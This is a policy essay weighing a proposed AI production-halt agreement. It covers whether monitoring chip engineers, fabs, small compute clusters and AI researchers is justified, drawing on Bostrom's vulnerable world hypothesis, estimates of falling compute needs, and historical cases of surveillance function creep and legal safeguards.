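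Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He includes events short of extinction because he thinks losses on this scale could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

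One remedy is what he calls preventive policing, the ability to stop almost any individual or small group before it acts. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 percent of world output.

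Bostrom does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and concludes only that it gives a reason for stronger surveillance, which other considerations could outweigh. He warns that even a system kept in reserve would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests starting with partial measures where the danger seems greatest. His examples from biotechnology include tracking key equipment and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff.

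His argument also supports different remedies for different dangers. Panopticon-style policing is for technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. When powerful states have an incentive to do something destructive, he doubts domestic surveillance would help and thinks it could make matters worse. He prefers strong global governance, including inspections as intrusive as necessary. A race between states to build superintelligence is one of his examples of this second danger.

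Covert chip production is also mainly a danger from states, since no small group could build an advanced fab. So Bostrom's reasoning supports giving inspectors access to fabs far more than it supports watching whole populations. If better algorithms let a few people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, the case for watching individuals would be stronger, but monitoring fabs would no longer address the danger, because the computers would already be in people's homes.

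In his reply to Bostrom, a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had seen no data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs, hacking or similar means. He also cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, and worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios will distort policy. Without such data, Bostrom has no measured probability to weigh against the harms of surveillance, though he could still be right, because a black ball might come without any prior trend.

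In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. He proposes two milder remedies: mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, and working against totalitarian movements. He presents these as additions to Bostrom's remedies. A novel is weak evidence of how often repression produces mass murderers, but a less dramatic version of the worry applies to chip engineers. An engineer whom the state treats as a suspect for 20 years may be more willing to listen to a recruiter and less willing to report one.

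### Does the risk of extinction justify more?

An argument from extinction to very intrusive monitoring of chip production would need something like the following premises:

1. Continued AI development carries a substantial risk of killing everyone.
2. A production halt would remove much of that risk if nobody resumed in secret.
3. Very intrusive monitoring would prevent covert resumption much more reliably than milder measures.
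4. The monitoring would not create a comparable danger of its own.
5. A measure that prevents far more harm than it causes is justified, even if it severely restricts people's rights.

On the first premise, Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed humans at every task. These are opinions about an event with no precedent, so some scepticism is fair. The premise holds even under moderate scepticism, because a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to eight million expected deaths.

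People who accept the danger may still object to the second premise because they prefer other remedies. Some would monitor data centres closely enough to prevent the use of chips from a secret fab, and others would focus on defences against dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would suffice, because some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may always be easier to carry out than to stop. They have less reason to dismiss data-centre monitoring, since it is part of their own plan. The more reliable that monitoring is, the less they would gain by also surveilling chip workers.

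The third premise is the weakest. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10 percent, of which 0.5 percentage points would come from covert chip production during a halt. If audits, inspections and whistleblowers removed four-fifths of that, 0.1 points would remain. If tracking every specialist's location then removed a fifth of the remainder, it would reduce the total risk by 0.02 points, or one in 5,000. These figures are invented, but they show that the benefit of tracking can be hundreds of times smaller than the risk that supporters cite to justify it.

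One in 5,000 is still a large benefit when the loss is everyone's life, so the fourth premise matters too. Let g be the amount by which a measure reduces the probability of extinction, t the amount by which it raises the probability of lasting tyranny, and b the badness of such a tyranny as a fraction of the badness of extinction. Leaving aside smaller costs, the measure does more good than harm only if:

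g > tb

If tracking raised the chance of lasting tyranny by one in 1,000, and such a tyranny were a quarter as bad as extinction, the right-hand side would be 0.025 percentage points. That is slightly more than the benefit of 0.02 points, so the tracking would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate t or b with any precision, and slightly different guesses would reverse the result. But anyone who justifies tracking by a small reduction in the risk of extinction also has to count a small increase in the risk of tyranny.

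The fifth premise is a moral claim that many people reject. If only expected deaths count, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives, which could seem to justify almost any intrusion. Even supporters of a halt don't reason this way consistently. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring consumer computers is "certainly not morally desirable", whether or not it would work.

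Courts also do not accept that a grave enough danger, by itself, makes a measure proportionate. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004, most of the judges in its highest court accepted that an emergency threatened the life of the nation. The court still ruled against the detentions, partly because British suspects who seemed to pose a similar threat remained free.

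Supporters of a halt have a better argument, which is about timing. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies warns that plans that do not depend on stopping AI soon have "higher costs to personal freedoms". If dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, governments that delay may have to watch many more people. This is a good reason to set up supplier audits and fab inspections early, but it does not justify bringing in the harsher measures at the same time, since the point of acting early is to avoid them.

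### The dispute over authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement has elements "that could be misused for authoritarian abuse", including the tracking of researchers. They answer that the present course carries a far greater risk. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently. Preventing this would give societies time to develop institutions that could govern such a technology.

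They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and that it inspects nuclear plants and restricts some research. Where the agreement expanded a government's powers, they suggest that multilateral control, narrow authority and transparency would reduce the danger.

Scher and colleagues' reply is most persuasive to readers who think developers will learn to control superintelligence, because only a controllable system could give its owners dictatorial power. But Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to learn this in time. On their view, extinction is the likelier result of the present course, so the comparison with dictatorship is a secondary argument.

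It also compares the whole agreement with having no agreement. That comparison may justify a halt, but it does not show that a halt needs to track researchers. If supplier audits and fab inspections prevented nearly as much covert production without tracking people as with it, they would also prevent nearly as much concentration of AI power, with less danger of abuse. The precedents are also less reassuring than they seem, as the American phone-records programme showed.

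Critics can also point out that a halt might last for decades, and that its first overseers would be two governments, one of them a one-party state that already monitors its citizens closely. Security agencies could use existing AI models, which would remain in service, to read far more messages than human officers could. Hobson and Corry (2023), responding in *Existential security* to a related proposal by the political scientist Nathan Sears, ask in their subtitle whether such a policy means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". The question has some force because, under the draft, Washington and Beijing could each veto any change to the rules, while the people under surveillance would have no vote.

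Bostrom partly answers this kind of criticism by suggesting that a surveillance system designed carefully in calm times might pre-empt a worse one built by a frightened government in a crisis. That is possible, and it favours agreeing on limits before a halt begins. But the argument assumes that the careful system would satisfy governments in a crisis, and they might expand it instead.

On balance, Scher and colleagues make a reasonable case that an enforced halt would be less dangerous to liberty than an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Their case for tracking individuals is weaker, because other parts of their plan provide most of the protection.

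### What former workers could fairly demand

Monitoring former chip workers raises a further problem, because their only link to a violation is a job that was legal and often admired when they did it. Consent would help, but it is hard to obtain fairly from people who chose their careers before anyone proposed a halt. Those who have just lost their jobs because of the halt also could not easily refuse monitoring if their financial support depended on it. If parts of the industry stayed open, states could obtain more meaningful consent from people who entered it later.

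Compensation is easier to arrange. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, which could cover the owners of AI chips. An engineer who could no longer use their skills because of the halt would probably have no similar claim. Employment law offers a better model. In Germany, an employer that wants to stop former staff from joining competitors must pay them at least half their previous earnings, and the restriction can last no more than two years. China has the same two-year limit and also requires compensation. Paying 5,000 specialists half of a $200,000 salary to stay out of certain jobs would cost governments $500 million a year. People who only had to file a report would need much less compensation.

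A halt of 30 years would last for most of an engineer's career, so monitoring should not automatically continue until the halt ends. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of two former KGB officers, whom Lithuania had placed under a lasting ban from many private-sector jobs roughly a decade after they left the service. Chip engineers have a stronger moral claim to be free of such restrictions than former secret policemen do. A fair rule would remove each person from the register after a few years unless the authorities could show that the person's skills were still scarce and useful to a violator. Some lithography specialists would then stay on the register for a long time, while most process engineers would leave it much sooner.

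Monitored people would also need a way to challenge mistakes. Article VIII of the draft lets researchers ask which work is restricted, but Article IX does not say how someone could see their record or contest being monitored. The United Nations faced this problem with its list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda. In the *Kadi* case (2008), the EU Court of Justice annulled European sanctions on a Saudi businessman on that list because nobody had told him the evidence against him or let him answer it. The following year, the UN created an ombudsperson to consider requests for removal. Chip engineers would need at least this kind of review from the start, and they should not have to prove that they no longer know how to make chips before monitoring can end.

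## Whether targeted monitoring would stay targeted

A register that was fair when it opened could be much larger and more intrusive ten years later. Opponents of a production halt expect this because, as algorithms improve, dangerous AI will need fewer chips, and a violator will have fewer chips to hide. Inspectors will then have to search more places and watch more people, and governments that already hold monitoring powers will find it easier to extend them than to admit that the halt is failing. If all of this is right, monitoring that starts with a few suppliers and fabs could expand to cover everyone's computers.

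### How fast computing needs could fall

If a training run takes N₀ chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number needed after t years is:

N = N₀/rᵗ

If the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a requirement of 100,000 H100-equivalents would shrink to about 410 after five years, and the wafers needed for their processors would drop from 2,400 to about ten. After ten years, 5 to 17 consumer PCs would be enough.

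Newer estimates of the rate differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about threefold, but it bases this on the price of running open models, so it supports the same figure for training only indirectly. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

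Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for individual models that matched an earlier capability with less computing power. It finds reductions ranging from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but it has few data points and describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits trends to the models that reached each capability level with the least computing power, then averages those trends using subjective weights.

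| Annual fall in computing needs | H100-equivalents needed after five years | Wafers needed for the processors | Years until 16 H100-equivalents are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9,500 | 230 | 19 |
| 2-fold | 3,100 | 75 | 13 |
| 3-fold | 410 | 10 | 8 |
| 6-fold | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 60-fold | less than 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column uses the size below which clusters go unmonitored under the draft treaty. All the figures start from 100,000 chips, but nobody knows how many a dangerous model would take. The table is therefore a better guide to the speed of the decline than to the year monitoring would fail.

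Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that almost all the evidence points to the compute needed for a given capability falling several times a year, possibly ten or more. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The sixtyfold estimate is for developers catching up with a capability that someone has already reached, so a lower rate is probably a better guide to a violator trying to build something more capable than any existing model.

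There is also evidence that a halt would itself slow the decline in the computing power AI needs. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of this gain. They trained small language models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to perform as well. At this small scale, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total, and they estimated that those they had not tested gave less than another tenfold.

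Most of the remaining gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computing power than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that efficiency would have appeared to improve much less if computing power had not been growing. A production halt would stop that growth, so it would probably also slow the fall in computing needs.

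A gain of less than 100-fold in eleven years is at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would still need about 12,000 in five years, and satellites can usually find a data centre of that size if nobody has tried to hide it. But the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the results for larger scales are extrapolations. A hidden cluster of a few hundred modern chips could train far larger models than those in the experiments, so it might benefit from more of the gains.

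Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut computing needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. A steady decline would give governments time to respond, but a jump could leave inspectors looking for clusters seven times larger than a violator needed. The capacity worth hiding will very likely shrink, but it is unclear from the estimates whether governments would have two years to prepare or nearly twenty.

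### Why the search for fabs would widen less

Ten wafers would fit in a single carrier, but making them would still take a complete set of chipmaking machines, so inspectors could keep looking for those machines and their spare parts.

A violator who needed fewer chips, however, could use older technology. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has about an eighth of the H100's performance and a die of almost the same size, and TSMC made it without EUV machines. About 3,300 V100s would match 410 H100s and would take around 80 wafers at the same yield. Inspectors would therefore also have to cover fabs of that generation, including some run by GlobalFoundries and Intel. The draft treaty's 28-nanometre definition of an advanced chip already includes chips of that generation. Inspectors would have to monitor more factories and engineers, but would have no reason to monitor the general public.

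*The Closing Window* considers the more radical possibility of a new way to make AI chips without a large fab. Inspectors could then no longer rely on watching a few suppliers and conspicuous buildings. The paper calls this speculative and unlikely in the near term, since chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes and new methods have taken decades to mature.

Few violators who needed only 410 chips would build a fab, because about 50,000 times as many frontier AI chips already exist. Falling computing needs therefore do little to justify watching former chip workers more closely, and would mainly increase the pressure to watch people who own, sell or repair chips.

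### Searching for small clusters

The signs that inspectors rely on disappear as data centres shrink. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container cooled by the type of unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. The paper cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 100 kilowatts, scattered among millions of ordinary electricity customers with similar loads.

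Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000, but do not list them as useful at 100. For domestic searches at that smallest size, the methods they rate highly include sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers, and monitoring of smugglers and repair shops. Searching for smaller clusters would therefore change both the extent and the kind of monitoring, from looking at buildings to deceiving and watching people.

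They expect to find clusters of more than 100 H100-equivalents within 100 days and those of more than 16 within two years. They do not expect to ever register single chips, but they concede the limit of 16 might have to be lowered, for example to 8.

Distributed training, which splits a training run among many small clusters, would increase the pressure to widen monitoring. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. They would have to analyse the traffic of customers with no link to AI, which would resemble the automated analysis that the EU Court called a serious interference with people's rights. Among the proposals, this is the clearest case of a limited agreement leading to something close to mass surveillance.

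*The Closing Window* predicts that controlling computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring consumer computers on moral grounds and are also unsure that it is possible. In that case, governments would have to choose between giving up this form of control and trying to watch everyone. The argument that monitoring would expand assumes that they would try to watch everyone. Frightened governments might, but it is not inevitable, especially if they were unlikely to succeed.

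### Restricting research instead

To avoid that choice, Scher and colleagues would restrict research that reduces the number of chips needed to train AI. Restrictions that only slowed this research would delay the problem without removing it. Suppose they cut the yearly reduction from threefold to 1.5-fold. A training run that initially needed 100,000 chips would still need about 1,700 after ten years, instead of fewer than two. But it would fall below 10,000 chips, the limit of reliable satellite detection, in under six years.

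They would also replace some monitoring of computers with monitoring of researchers, a group that could be far smaller than the number of people who own a computer. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues count about 70,000 people at the main AI conferences, though they estimate that millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

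But monitoring research would be more intrusive for the people it covered. An inspector can count machines without learning what anyone thinks, whereas someone might break the research rules through an idea, a conversation or a draft paper. The draft agreement also forbids states to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible.

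The draft makes those restrictions easy to widen. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately for up to 30 days, after which both the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change. Any such change would also affect whom Article IX covers. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, as fields that might eventually need restrictions, so a neuroscientist could come under monitoring for work they already do.

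Research is also harder to detect than chip production. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware might be enough to work on a new approach to AI. With no unusual building or purchase to find, inspectors would be tempted to read messages and files. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate, and that restrictions on people would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would then need to monitor computers again to check what existing models were doing.

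Restricting research would probably keep more people out of the monitoring system than it brought in, if the restricted topics stayed narrow. Whether the topics stay narrow depends on how governments use the powers they already have.

### Powers that grew

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 is an example of function creep. Public debate about the law centred on terrorism and serious crime, but the Act also let local councils authorise covert surveillance to prevent any crime or disorder. Councils used it against people suspected of dropping litter or letting their dogs foul the pavement. In 2008 Poole council secretly watched a couple and their three children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful.

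The law described the power's purpose so loosely that officials could think it covered school admissions, even though Parliament had not extended it to them. The purpose of a register created "to prevent covert AI development" could be read just as broadly.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Messages between those foreigners and Americans end up in the same databases, and the FBI has searched them for information about Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for people arrested at protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it tightened the rules on FBI searches but required more kinds of companies to assist and added international drug trafficking as a subject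 for collection. A proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House on a tied vote.

Singapore's government promised during the Covid-19 pandemic that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it told parliament that the police could also obtain the data and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

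In the American and Singaporean cases, officials wanted a further use for data that the state already had or could easily obtain. A register of engineers' addresses, employers and travel could be just as attractive to tax or immigration officers. Pressure to expand monitoring can also arise without any abuse. War on the Rocks notes that monitoring always leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more monitoring. Stored records may also reveal more as analysis improves.

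These cases show that function creep happens, but not how often. Scandals attract attention, while hardly anyone writes about a surveillance power that officials have used for 20 years as lawmakers intended.

### Powers that shrank or ended

Governments do sometimes give up powers. After the Poole case, Parliament required councils to get a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance and limited most of it to offences punishable by at least six months in prison. Councils used it much less afterwards. Britain abolished its identity-card scheme in 2010 and destroyed the register's hard drives early the next year. In the United States, the expanded version of Section 215, the legal basis for the old phone-records programme, lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not agree on a renewal.

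Arms control offers closer parallels. Scher and colleagues note that a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites. Those inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals have been unusually stable. Members first amended them 22 years after the treaty took effect, in 2019, to add the family of nerve agents used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The IAEA's powers grew to cover more sites and records after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme, but the agency did not begin to monitor ordinary citizens.

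International inspection has probably expanded more slowly than domestic surveillance because states must consent to what foreign inspectors do on their territory. By that reasoning, supplier audits and fab inspections are fairly likely to stay targeted. The domestic agencies that would monitor researchers under Article IX are more likely to expand their work, since a government can give its own agency new tasks without other states' consent.

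The draft's decision rules would also make monitoring hard to end. The agreement has no expiry date, and each power has a veto, so China could keep open a register that the United States wanted to close. The review conferences every three years could discuss ending monitoring, but the draft gives them no power to decide it.

### Matching safeguards to the risks

As computing needs fall, inspectors will have reasons to add new jobs and equipment to their lists. The agreement could require them to work from a list that only a formal amendment could extend. The chemical weapons lists are good evidence that this can work. American wiretap law is less encouraging. It restricts most police wiretaps to a list of offences, and Congress has repeatedly lengthened that list. But legislators had to vote for each addition in public, which makes gradual expansion easier to notice.

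The agreement could also set a minimum cluster size below which inspectors would not search, however much algorithms improved. This would keep the search from reaching consumer computers, but it would also mean admitting in advance that the halt might one day stop working, which supporters may find hard to accept. The minimum would protect the public from a wider search only if officials could not lower it whenever it became inconvenient.

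Independent authorisation would make each search harder to widen, although its record is mixed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications for individual surveillance between 1979 and 2012. Critics call the court a rubber stamp, while defenders reply that officials withdraw or revise weak applications before it rules. British councils' use of surveillance fell after magistrates became involved, but the higher threshold for offences took effect at the same time, so the magistrates' contribution is unclear.

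Simple changes in procedure can greatly reduce how often officials search the data they hold. The FBI made about three million searches of Section 702 data about Americans in 2021 and about 57,000 in 2023. More than half of the 2021 searches concerned attempts by foreign hackers to break into critical infrastructure, so the total would have fallen anyway. But the FBI had also changed its software so that staff had to choose to include this data in a search, and had begun to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. An inspecting body could build similar obstacles into its own databases.

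Outsiders could see that FBI searches had fallen because the counts were published. For chip monitoring, the inspecting body could publish how many people were on the register, how often officials searched it, and how many searches led to an inspection. Counts can mislead if an agency changes its definitions, and they omit searches that officials fail to log. They would still show if the register had grown from 5,000 people to 50,000.

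Bans on using monitoring data for other purposes work best when they are absolute and the law states them clearly. German law forbids the authorities to use lorry-toll data for anything except tolls, so in 2005 the police could not use it to look for a lorry driver who had killed a car-park attendant. Ministers proposed an exception for serious crime, but parliament did not adopt it. Yet in 2021, despite a legal ban, police in Mainz obtained data from a Covid-19 check-in app to find witnesses to a fatal fall. A ban is therefore safer if the inspecting body also collects less data, which leaves less for officials to misuse.

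Setting dates for deleting records limits how much information can be misused later. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's indefinite storage of DNA from people who had not been convicted. The government then removed more than 1.7 million profiles from its database, but this took a new law and about five years. A chip register that deleted records automatically would avoid such a delay.

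Expiry clauses would reverse the effect of the draft's consensus rule, because monitoring would end unless both powers agreed to renew it. Legislatures sometimes let a power lapse, as Congress did with Section 215, but more often they renew it. Britain passed a "temporary" anti-terrorism law within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, and kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent one more than 25 years later. An expiry clause is more useful if the government must publish evidence of results before each vote.

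Appeals can correct individual mistakes. Most people who have completed an appeal to the UN's sanctions ombudsperson have come off the list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters. But people can appeal only if they know about the monitoring. The family in Poole could bring a case because the council told them what it had done. The authorities would need to notify former chip workers when adding them to the register and each time they renewed an entry.

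### States without independent courts

Nearly all of these safeguards rely on someone who can defy the government, such as a judge, a journalist or an opposition politician. China has courts and privacy laws, but the Communist Party controls the courts and the security services. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid-19 health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which restricted their movements and stopped some from protesting about frozen deposits. The authorities disciplined five officials after a public outcry, so public anger could still have some effect, but the customers depended on their case becoming a national scandal. When China retired a related travel-tracking service that December, the state phone companies said they would delete its data, but outsiders had no way to check.

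A Chinese engineer could not depend on an appeal to stop monitoring that the government wanted to continue. Published counts would be unreliable for the same reason. Expiry clauses might work better, because they could end the agreement's authority for the monitoring without a ruling from a Chinese court, though the government could still continue it under its own laws.

China's government can already monitor its own engineers without a chip agreement. An agreement might give it an international justification for measures at home, and Article X would give it unfiltered information about people in other countries. Foreign engineers would be much safer if the technical body withheld their names from China. It would have to withhold them from the United States as well, since American courts offer limited protection to foreigners abroad.

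In countries with weak courts, inspectors should rely as much as possible on machines, materials and sites. A count of lithography machines reveals almost nothing about the private lives of the people who run them, and another state's inspectors can check it. Interviews and employment records are more dangerous, because the government could use them to identify people who had spoken to foreigners. Inspectors would have good reason to limit interviews and records to sites they already suspected, and to arrange a safe way out for witnesses first.
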